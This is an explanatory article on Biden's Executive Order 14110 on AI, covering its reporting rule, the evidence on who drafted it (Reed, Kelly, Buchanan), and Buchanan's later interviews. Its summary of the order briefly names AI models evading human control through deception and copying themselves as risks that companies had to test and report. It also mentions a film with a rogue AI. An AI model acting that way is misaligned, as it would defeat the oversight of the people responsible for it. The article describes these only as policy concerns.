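# Ben Buchanan's role in drafting Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI

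## What was Executive Order 14110, and what was Ben Buchanan's job?

Executive Order 14110 was the Biden administration's main act on artificial intelligence. It set out US federal policy on AI and gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

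Ben Buchanan, a scholar of AI and cybersecurity, was the White House special adviser for AI when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He is sometimes described as one of the order's principal drafters, along with Bruce Reed, then a White House deputy chief of staff. The order covers subjects ranging from DNA synthesis to tenant screening.

### What a president can do by order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power. Within those limits, a president can tell a department to write guidance, propose a regulation, change how it buys software or report back by a certain date. A president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, or to impose new duties on private companies without a statute authorizing them. The next president can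 cancel the order by signing a new one.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), 39 pages long in the official printing, ends with provisions that subject the whole order to existing law and available funding, and that give no one the right to enforce it against the government in court. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, so Biden could only encourage them to act. Summaries sometimes miss this distinction. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, write that the order instructs the commission to use its rulemaking powers on AI, but the order only encourages it to consider doing so "as it deems appropriate".

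The White House used an executive order, despite its limits, because Congress had passed no law regulating the companies that build advanced AI. Congress had passed narrower legislation. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute and cites another, the Advancing American AI Act, on how agencies should list their own uses of the technology. Until October 2023 the White House had worked mostly with tools weaker than an order. Dougall and Ostrowski list the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles; a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency that leading AI companies made from July 2023. An order could bind agencies immediately and apply older statutes to companies.

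If Biden had waited for Congress to act on AI, his term would have ended first. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) still described dozens of bills that members had introduced in the House and Senate.

### Eight policy areas and a long list of deadlines

Section 2 of the order sets out eight principles. Sections 4 to 11 cover them in sequence and assign named officials tasks under each one. The table lists one task from each of these sections.

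| Policy area | Example of a task | Responsible official or agency | Days from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Write guidelines for developing AI safely and for testing it | Commerce Department, through NIST | 270 |
| Innovation and competition | Launch a pilot of a shared national AI research resource | National Science Foundation | 90 |
| Workers | Publish best practices for employers that use AI | Labor Secretary | 180 |
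| Equity and civil rights | Report on AI in the criminal justice system | Attorney General | 365 |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Set up a task force on AI in health and human services | Health Secretary | 90 |
| Privacy | Write guidelines for judging one family of privacy-protecting techniques | Commerce Department, through NIST | 365 |
| Government's own use of AI | Issue guidance requiring a chief AI officer at each agency | Office of Management and Budget | 150 |
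| Leadership abroad | Plan international work on AI standards | Commerce Department | 270 |

The deadlines were short by the standards of federal agencies. The earliest fell after 30 days. The longest counted from signing gave the National Science Foundation 540 days to establish four more AI research institutes. It expired in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order.

Many of the order's tasks end in a report, a guideline or a consultation. On visas for exchange visitors, the Secretary of State only had to "consider" starting a rulemaking. Open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download and change, were already contentious because users can remove the safeguards. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and send the president recommendations, but it didn't restrict the models. Section 4.8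 likewise left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum, with a draft due in 270 days. Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024.

Very little of this applied directly to private companies. Some of it affected them through conditions on federal funding, as when agencies that fund life-science research had to make grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. This was meant to guard against someone using AI to help design a pathogen and then ordering the parts. The order went further with cloud computing companies, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations requiring them to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Biden relied for those regulations on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over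 cyberattacks declared in 2015.

Nowhere did the order make a company get permission before it trained or released a model. Its most direct demand was for information.

### The reporting rule

Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days, which meant by 28 January 2024. Companies came under it if they were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defines this as a model that

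- learned from broad data, generally without human labelling of each example;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with dangerous abilities meets the definition even if the company adds technical safeguards meant to block users' access to those abilities.

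These companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training work and the physical and digital security around it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected the weights from theft. Finally, they had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote its guidance for those tests, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself.

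Separately, any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

A definition that turns on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The working test was therefore the amount of arithmetic. An "operation" here is a single calculation on whole numbers or on decimals, and until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these figures applied:

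| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, on machines in one data centre joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second |

The model figures are totals for a whole training run, while the cluster figure is a speed. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It would reach the threshold for a biological model in 1,000 seconds, or just under seventeen minutes. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum. The lower threshold for biological models covered specialised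 models far smaller than the leading chatbots, in the field where the drafters evidently saw the most serious risk of misuse.

An executive order alone could not oblige a private firm to hand over its test results, so Section 4.2 invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The section cites the act without specifying a particular power. The stated purpose of the reports is to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. This wording fits a law about supply, with safety testing included as part of what makes the supply dependable.

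Under the rule, a developer whose model did alarmingly well on a bioweapons test had to report the result and describe any measures taken. The model did not have to meet any standard, and section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop its release. The rule gave the government early knowledge of such results, which companies had previously shared only if they chose to.

### Revocation and what followed

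Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting rule lost its basis because it had existed only as a presidential instruction to the Commerce Department.

The nearest successor to Executive Order 14110 is Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It allows developers to voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it disclaims any mandatory licence. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it was still refusing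 to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The system may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to one advanced model, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the arrangement as de facto licensing.

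### Buchanan's post

Buchanan came to the White House from Georgetown University, where he was a professor researching AI and cybersecurity. His background was in security studies, and he had a doctorate from King's College London. The first of his three books, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, is about how states can mistake each other's defensive hacking for preparation to attack. *The Hacker and the State* covers how governments use hacking in everyday rivalry, and *The New Fire*, written with Andrew Imbrie, covers AI and the competition between democracies and autocracies.

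Ben Buchanan served in the Biden White House for all four years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Ben Buchanan*. From 2021 he worked at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy, where he became director for technology and national security. He was special adviser for AI from June 2023, a few months before Biden signed the order, until January 2025. He then joined the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies as an assistant professor.

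Buchanan's biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation that has hosted him as a speaker, describes his job as "coordinating the Biden Administration actions on AI". The society notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the wording is probably close to his own. That is a claim to broad responsibility, but coordinating an administration's actions is different from writing or settling the text of an order, and the biography doesn't mention drafting.

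Buchanan was also working at the National Security Council in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The subject was within his field there, but neither biography describes any work he did on it.

Reed was the more senior of the two men. He had directed domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House and had been Biden's chief of staff for part of Biden's vice-presidency. The order directed the deputy chief of staff for policy, the post Reed held, to chair a new White House AI Council, convene a task force on hiring AI specialists, and oversee the draft national security memorandum with the national security adviser.

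The order gives no such role to the special adviser for AI, the post Buchanan held. Section 12 lists 28 officials besides the chair as members of the AI Council, from the Secretary of State to the director of the Gender Policy Council, and the special adviser is not among them. This is weak evidence about who wrote the order, because an order assigns work to officials who run agencies or White House offices, and an adviser may write much of it without appearing in it.

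## How was the order written, and what part did Buchanan have?

Biden's staff wrote Executive Order 14110 between the spring and autumn of 2023. Bruce Reed led the work, and the administration publicly credited Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, more specifically than anyone else for the contents. No official, colleague or news organisation calls Ben Buchanan a drafter in the main accounts of how the order was written. He may still have written some of it, because his post put him close to Reed during the drafting and parts of the order match arguments he had made for years.

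The president is the only author named on an executive order, but many people work on the text. White House staff decide what the order should do, departments comment on the tasks they will have to carry out, and the budget office and the Justice Department review the wording. "Drafting" can therefore mean anything from writing a whole section to sending comments, and officials and reporters used the word loosely when describing work on this order.

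### From a ChatGPT demonstration to the Oval Office

Biden watched a demonstration of ChatGPT in April 2023. NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy* reports that the chatbot summarised a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware for a first-grader, then for a new lawyer, then as a Bruce Springsteen lyric. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, by Landers and Barr (2023) for ABC News, reports that he also saw AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and deepfake videos of himself. Voice cloning made a particular impression on him. Reed told the Associated Press, in a report that Fortune (2023) published on the day of the signing, that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

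Reed was meeting critics of the industry in the same months. In the spring he met with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders were known for attacking social media companies. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with the risks of social media, the AP reported, and he told his staff not to move "at a normal government pace" on AI.

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. In June, Biden discussed AI with civil society groups at a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. That month he also talked to Barack Obama about AI, and Buchanan became special adviser for AI.

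On 21 July seven companies made the first of the voluntary commitments, including a promise to have outsiders test their models before release. Eight more companies joined in September, bringing the total to the 15 that Buchanan cited in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). In July, when Buchanan had been in his new post for a few weeks, the White House said it was already developing an executive order. The order's reporting rule later built on the voluntary commitments.

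Reed held meetings on AI three times a week. The president's science advisory council and the cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. At a cabinet meeting in October, Biden urged the departments to work together on policy recommendations, with Commerce and Homeland Security taking the lead on national security, according to Landers and Barr. The signing was then less than a month away, and the White House had been developing the order since at least July, so the departments were probably adding to or correcting an existing text.

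Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. This pressure helps explain why the order covers tenant screening and the criminal justice system as well as bioweapons and very large models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former administration official who worked on its earlier AI principles, told the AP that police and border agencies' use of AI was among the hardest problems inside the government.

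The last step in the AP's account is an Oval Office meeting on Thursday 26 October, four days before the signing, where Biden gathered his aides to review and finalise the order. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the election of a new House speaker. The AP doesn't list who attended or what they changed. An official told Landers and Barr that Biden was involved "at every turn" in the drafting. Aides often say such things about presidents, but the length of the meeting suggests that he did more than approve a finished document.

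In the best-known story about the order's origins, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew, during a weekend at Camp David. Reed, who watched it with him, told the AP afterwards that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about", suggesting that the film added to worries Biden may already have had. The film came too late to have started the effort, although people have retold the story as though it prompted US policy on AI. It opened in July 2023, three months after the ChatGPT demonstration and two months after the company heads' visit.

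### Reed in the lead

Politico's November 2023 profile of Reed says that he led the creation of the order, and the rest of the evidence is consistent with this. The AP went to him for its account of Biden's thinking. Three months after the signing, he was convening the White House AI Council, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan said that Reed, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the president "gave us top cover at every turn". "Top cover" is a military phrase for protection from above, which here means senior officials making it possible for others to act.

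The accounts credit Reed with running the process. A deputy chief of staff does this by deciding what goes into an order, settling disputes between departments and taking the result to the president. Reed had been a speechwriter early in his career and may well have edited parts of this order heavily, but the accounts don't attribute any particular section to him.

Jeff Zients, the chief of staff and Reed's superior, passed on Biden's instruction to hurry and was one of the three officials with whom Obama kept in touch. Buchanan told an audience in December 2024 that the government moves "much faster" when Zients cares about something. Nobody has suggested that Zients worked on the order's wording.

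### How Obama came to have "helped draft" it

Landers and Barr write in their headline that Obama helped Biden "draft" the order. In their opening sentence, they cite aides and use the same verb for the White House's AI policy. They then report that Obama met leaders of AI companies and pressed them about bias and discrimination as well as national security. He also talked to congressional leaders, including the Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, about regulation, and consulted academics and advocacy groups. Zients called his advice "critical", but none of the work described in the article involves writing or even commenting on a draft.

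NBC News, also relying on aides to both men, described this activity as input. After the June phone call, Biden asked Obama to consult with his staff, and the two presidents continued the discussion over lunch. Obama then kept in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan through the summer and autumn. The two teams were in contact about a dozen times, including while the White House was finalising the order. The aides thought Obama had been particularly useful in preparing companies to accept outside testing of their models. If so, his clearest contribution was to the voluntary commitments.

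The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* covered the same calls and meetings but enlarged Obama's role, saying Biden had brought him in to help "create" the order. The facts in all three articles support calling him an "adviser". He may have seen a draft, since the contacts continued to the end, but his aides had good reason to mention it if he had rewritten anything, and they didn't.

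The phrase "helped draft" appeared in a headline about a former president on the basis of a dozen contacts and some meetings. Buchanan, who worked on AI full-time as a White House adviser, could be described the same way even more easily, whether or not he wrote any of the order.

### The aide whom officials credit by name

Elizabeth Kelly worked at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. In February 2024 the administration made her the first director of the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST for testing advanced models. The Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, is the most detailed official statement about anyone's work on the order.

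In the release, Reed calls Kelly "a driving force" behind the order, and Lael Brainard, who ran the National Economic Council, calls her "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of it. The release then limits the claim to the order's "domestic components" and lists the subjects she led on as competition, privacy, workers and consumers, which correspond closely to four of the order's eight policy areas. An administration official also told TIME that she had been involved in developing the order from the beginning.

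The AP's first report of Kelly's appointment, *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute* (2024), said that she had "played an integral role in drafting" the order and attributed this to an anonymous official. A later version of the AP's story, published by Newsday (2024), attributed the same words to a Commerce Department statement. The department's published release does not contain the word "drafting", so either the department put out another statement or the AP kept its earlier phrase and changed the attribution.

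Kelly described her role more carefully than the AP did. In a July 2024 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she started to say "I was the" but corrected herself to "one of the driving forces behind the AI executive order", according to the transcript in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

Press releases about new appointments are generous with praise, but this one is still much better evidence of Kelly's role than anyone has produced of Buchanan's. Reed and Brainard put their names to the praise, both were in a position to know, and the release identifies the parts of the order she worked on. If the order had a principal drafter other than Reed, the documented case for Kelly is stronger than the case for Buchanan. Buchanan has called her "a key partner", which implies that they worked together but leaves open how they divided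 the writing.

### The evidence on Buchanan

Other people describe Buchanan's job in broad terms. The Federalist Society biography credits him with coordination, and neither it nor the Knight First Amendment Institute biography mentions drafting. The host of the Washington AI Network interview introduced him as the government's lead AI adviser. Gregory Allen, who runs the AI centre at CSIS and has known Buchanan since about 2016, said that he had been "leading so many different policy initiatives on AI" from the chief of staff's office. On the day Biden signed the order, Buchanan explained it to reporters as the White House adviser for AI, as in Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*. That is normal work for an adviser on the subject and doesn't show who wrote the order.

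The verb closest to "draft" is "craft", in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article says that Jason Matheny, then a senior White House official, hired Buchanan and gave him the task of helping the administration craft its AI policies. Matheny held his White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, so he hired Buchanan at least sixteen months before Biden signed the order and at least five months before ChatGPT's public release. The hiring is evidence that Buchanan's job involved writing policy, but it isn't evidence of whether he helped write this order.

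Buchanan's most quoted remark on who wrote the order comes from a December 2024 interview with Allen at CSIS. A speaker on an earlier panel had complained that the order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights read as though one administration had written them and another had written the national security memorandum. Allen asked whether that was right. According to the transcript, published as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan answered that the administration's AI policy contained multitudes and "was written by the same people", and that he thought the documents were consistent.

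Buchanan was defending the consistency of four years of policy and did not say who the people were. His remark could be read as an admission of authorship, since he certainly worked on the memorandum. But within a few sentences he qualified the claim by crediting the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nelson left the White House in February 2023, before the work on the order, so exactly the same people cannot have written both documents. *Biden's AI Policy Team*, a critical survey of the staff by Pirate Wires, doubts that everyone writing the administration's AI policy even agreed on how much priority to give American leadership.

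Later in the same conversation, Buchanan came closer to claiming authorship, but of the memorandum rather than the order. When Allen raised a study of AI's energy needs that the memorandum had assigned to Buchanan's office, Buchanan called it "the tasking that we gave to ourselves", then added that the president had given it to them. The joke implies that he and his colleagues helped write the instruction. He made no similar remark about the order when he went through the administration's main documents for Allen. He said that it made much of the Blueprint's vision more concrete, and spoke of what "we" had done.

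Buchanan has been specific about credit for other policies. He told Allen that he belonged to the small group behind the October 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China, and named two others. He told ChinaTalk that he deserved no credit for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and named two colleagues who did. It is less clear what he means by "we" when he discusses the order. He could be being modest, or accurately describing a text with dozens of contributors.

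The circumstantial evidence that Buchanan helped draft the order starts with his position in the White House. He told ChinaTalk that in his later White House role he worked with the chief of staff's office and on domestic policy, where he "had more control" than before. Reed was a deputy in that office. The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats* instead describes Buchanan as an adviser to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, so his formal position was not entirely clear to outsiders. He was the official with AI in his title during the five months before the signing, when Reed was running several AI meetings a week, so it would be strange if nobody had asked Buchanan to write or correct anything.

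The order's text also matches Buchanan's views in two places, which makes it likely that they influenced it. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI, and the thresholds in the order's reporting rule are all measures of computation. He also told ChinaTalk that hiring technical staff was a "big priority" for him in the chief of staff's office, and that the government took on probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024. The order created a task force for that purpose. These matches don't show that he wrote the passages, because the colleagues he had worked with on the chip restrictions held the same view of computing power, as did outside experts, including some at RAND, a think tank that reportedly influenced the order.

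The Commerce Department's release credits Kelly with the domestic components, which implies that other people took charge of the rest. Buchanan's background would have made him a natural choice for the security sections. But only Landers and Barr assign those sections to anyone, and they name the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security.

Buchanan's lack of public credit for drafting the order counts against the claim, though less than it might seem. White House staff are supposed to leave the credit to the president while they serve. Officials praised Kelly's work on the order because she was moving to a new public post and the Commerce Department needed a press release. Buchanan stayed in the same job until the administration ended in January 2025, so no comparable occasion arose.

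Drafts and emails could show what part Buchanan had in writing the order. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, five years after he left office. The law also lets a former president keep confidential advice from his staff closed for up to twelve years, so the drafts may stay closed until 2037.

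## What has Buchanan said about the order since it was signed?

In interviews since the signing, Ben Buchanan has described Executive Order 14110 as requiring little of AI companies beyond the reporting rule, and the order's text mostly supports him. In the first half of 2024 he stressed that the government could force companies to hand over safety test results, but after Trump won the election that November, he stressed how little the administration had regulated them. He talks about what "we" did and doesn't identify any section as his own. Apart from his remark that the "same people" wrote the administration's AI policy, the interviews are more useful for understanding the order's purpose than for establishing who wrote it.

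### From "compels" to "light touch"

In March 2024, Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that the administration wanted AI talent in the government "to regulate the technology". He said agencies that already oversaw healthcare, finance and housing would apply existing law to AI, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it. The new AI Safety Institute would write standards for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the government would use the Defense Production Act to check that their developers were running the safety tests they had promised.

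In June Buchanan told Washington AI Network that the order used the Defense Production Act, "this wartime authority", to hold companies accountable, and that it "compels" them to turn over much more detailed test information than they had volunteered. "Compels" is accurate, because under section 4.2 of the order the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports. "Wartime" is less precise, because Congress passed the act during the Korean War but presidents have used it in peacetime ever since.

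Buchanan overstated the rule when he added that companies had to make sure their systems were safe and hand over the results before release. The rule set no safety standard and required information "on an ongoing basis" without tying it to a release date. Until NIST issued its testing guidance, a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report. Buchanan expected the guidance, due that July, to change this indirectly. Officials would base their compulsory questions on it, and he thought companies would adjust their procedures in response.

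Buchanan also acknowledged that the government had no authority to make companies tell the public what data they had trained on, to require watermarks on AI-generated content or to demand better security for AI systems. The day after the signing, Biden had invited four senators to the Oval Office to discuss AI. Buchanan, who was there, was impressed by how bipartisan the meeting was, but he said few bills had passed since. Meanwhile, he said, the administration was using "the full extent of executive authorities".

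When Buchanan spoke at CSIS on 9 December, Trump had won on a platform that promised to repeal the order. Buchanan now said that the administration had tried to take "a light touch on AI, including in the executive order", and that it had set rules of the road without any AI regulation. He hoped his successors would keep much of the order, which gave him a reason to present it as uncontroversial.

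"Compels" and "light touch" are compatible, because an order can force a few companies to file reports and still have a light touch overall. The denial of any regulation is harder to defend. A compulsory report is a mild form of regulation, and the order also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations for cloud computing companies. Section 4.3 went further for critical infrastructure such as power and water, directing White House officials to coordinate steps to "mandate" guidelines on AI risk there "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Buchanan's June remarks also suggest that the White House was already using its powers to the full, and that the touch was light partly because the law allowed nothing heavier.

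His account of the AI Safety Institute shifted in a similar way. In June he said it would study "sociotechnical" questions about how people and machines interact, as well as technical ones, and that its standards would inform what companies had to report. In December he called it "totally non-regulatory", with "no binding anything". The institute had no power to give orders, but its guidance would have shaped the compulsory reports. By March 2025 he was describing its focus as purely national security. He had also said the institute came out of the order, which is a simplification, since section 4.1 gives the work on guidelines to NIST and doesn't mention a new institute.

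In all three 2024 interviews, Buchanan said the government had met every deadline in the order. By December, this could only mean the deadlines that had already passed. The National Science Foundation had until April 2025 to set up its new research institutes, and the Commerce Department's guidance on detecting AI-generated content could arrive as late as the last days of December, 420 days after the signing.

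The claim is harder to assess for the national security memorandum. Buchanan had invited The Cipher Brief to "hold us to that deadline", referring to the end of July, and Biden issued the memorandum in October. However, the order only required officials to submit a proposed memorandum to the president within 270 days, by 26 July. If they did, the claim holds, though it rests mainly on the administration's own count.

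### The Klein interview

Buchanan gave his fullest account of the order's reasoning in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show released on 4 March 2025, six weeks after Trump revoked the order. He had called Klein after leaving office. Klein said that many former Biden officials were calling to describe their achievements, but that Buchanan seemed to want to warn people about what was coming. Klein also thought him a better witness than most because no AI lab was paying him.

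Buchanan expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term. He dislikes the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He wasn't sure AI would quite reach that point in four years, but he predicted it would come close, with systems that had remarkable breadth and exceeded human abilities in some cases. Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. By September 2026, OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, the first model it had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). AI already exceeds most people's abilities in several demanding fields, and Trump has two more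 years in office.

Buchanan thought the government was badly placed to follow AI development because it hadn't paid for it. The Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space, the internet and microprocessors, so officials understood those technologies and could steer them. Private companies had paid for modern AI. The reporting rule makes most sense as a way for the government to get information it would once have had as the funder.

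Buchanan told Klein that the rule was the closest the administration came to any kind of regulation. Companies had promised to run safety tests, and the order made them share the results and help the government understand where the technology was going. Buchanan said that the rule applied only to the top few labs. He also said that it had surprised them and hadn't pleased them all, and he cited this as proof that they hadn't asked for it. Some chief executives had estimated that complying would take one day of an employee's work.

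This summary leaves out the required reports on training plans, security and large computing clusters. The one-day estimate comes secondhand from unnamed executives. It is plausible for a company that had already tested its model and only had to send in the results.

Buchanan admitted that the administration "didn't have an answer" on open-weight models when Biden signed the order, so the order asked for advice. The Commerce Department opened a public consultation on 21 February 2024, according to CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), and published its report that July. Buchanan summarised the report as finding that open-weight models did a lot for innovation and that there was not yet evidence to justify constraining them, but that the government should keep watching as they improved. He said the administration had settled the matter for the time being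 "by not doing anything", and that Trump's officials would have to decide whether to continue that way.

Responding to Klein's unease about the race with China, Buchanan pointed out that the order expressed a willingness to work even with competitors on AI safety. Section 2 does commit the government to promoting safety principles and actions "with other nations, including our competitors", but this is a statement of policy that sets no deadline and names no official to carry it out. Buchanan had acted on it in May 2024, when he flew to Geneva to discuss AI with Chinese officials. The following month he told Washington AI Network that both sides had been candid and that the talks had not changed US restrictions on chip exports.

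Klein didn't think the two policies were so easy to reconcile. He called it "pretty damn antagonistic" to cut a rival off from the chips behind the next era's central technology. Buchanan replied that declining to sell someone your most advanced technology is not a declaration of war. He wanted the United States to use the lead it gained to work on safety and coordination, possibly including coordination with China, but Klein reminded him that he was no longer in power.

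### Klein's complaint

Klein was mainly frustrated that people told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but when he asked what to do about it, he said, "things get a little hazy". By Buchanan's own account, the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back. Nearly everything was voluntary, and the only demand was for safety data. Klein wanted to know what, in that case, the officials worried about safety were really arguing about with their accelerationist critics, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

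Buchanan answered that there was no contradiction between seeing from the trend lines that powerful AI was coming and not having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said officials should understand what they are doing before they act. He made an exception for chip controls, which he considered robustly good and worth doing early because they provided more time. Otherwise, he said, the administration had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that would help whoever came next. The next administration would have to decide whether to make voluntary testing mandatory and whether to keep the limits on military uses of AI.

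This is a reasonable defence of the reporting rule, which was meant to let the government learn more before deciding anything. It works less well for jobs, where Klein pressed him hardest. Klein worried that unemployment among marketing graduates might triple as new firms built themselves around AI. Buchanan said that officials had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but that any serious response would need Congress, which made it "an intellectual exercise" more than a policy one. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises and that he would like to see some ideas ready. Buchanan shared his dissatisfaction with the usual answers, such as retraining. He could have mentioned that section 6 of the order asked for reports on AI's effects on the labour market and on how well federal agencies could support displaced workers, though these were also requests for information.

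*Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an Understanding AI article by a former colleague of Klein's, discusses the same problem. It observes that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously but don't make clear what that would involve.

### Railroads and nuclear power

Buchanan's general defence of the order is that safety measures make a technology develop faster. He made this argument briefly at CSIS in December 2024 and at more length to Klein, who had just played him a clip of Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris that governments were too risk-averse about AI. Buchanan said that early American railroads had many crashes and deaths, and that people were reluctant to use them. Railroads then adopted block signalling, which warned of other trains on the same stretch of track, along with air brakes and standard track widths. These measures were not always popular, but in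 his view they made the railroad system of the late 1800s possible. He and his colleagues had studied the example and discussed it with Biden.

The order's opening section contains a milder version of Buchanan's idea, that getting AI's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks". History only partly supports his stronger version. Better brakes did let trains run faster, but Buchanan used the example at CSIS to argue for standards that are usually non-regulatory, and Congress made air brakes compulsory in 1893. The railroads are therefore at least as good an argument for binding rules, which the order mostly avoided.

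Klein's counterexample was nuclear power. A few frightening accidents, most of which killed few people, led to regulation so heavy that the industry's supporters believe it stifled the technology. Buchanan accepted that safety rules can do this, and called how to avoid it a profound question. He again answered that the administration had built expert institutions and required almost nothing. That protects the order from the charge of overregulating, but it also means the order isn't much of a test of whether safety rules speed AI up.

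### Andreessen's claim about start-ups

Klein also asked about an accusation by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had become a prominent Trump supporter. In the clip Klein played, Andreessen said that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met very senior White House staff in Washington in May 2024. According to Andreessen, the officials told them that in a second Biden term AI would be limited to two or three large companies under direct government control, with no start-ups.

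Andreessen had told a similar story to Bari Weiss in December 2024. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, he said officials had warned his team against funding AI start-ups, which were "not going to be allowed to exist". The introduction to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he had by then given at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political committees.

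Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competitiveness. When Klein asked whether Andreessen's description fitted their conversation, Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied it, and he didn't say whether this was the meeting Andreessen had described. He instead cited the administration's record, including the order's section on competition, guidance telling agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors, and the CHIPS and Science Act. He conceded that the cost of building ever-larger models pushes the industry towards big companies, but said the administration had been pushing against this.

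The record supports Buchanan's description of the order. Section 5.3 directs agencies to use their powers to "prevent dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors" and to create opportunities for small businesses. The order required no licence to build a model, and the reporting rule's high thresholds would have exempted almost every start-up. Two months after the alleged conversation, the report on open-weight models, which smaller companies often build on, recommended no restrictions.

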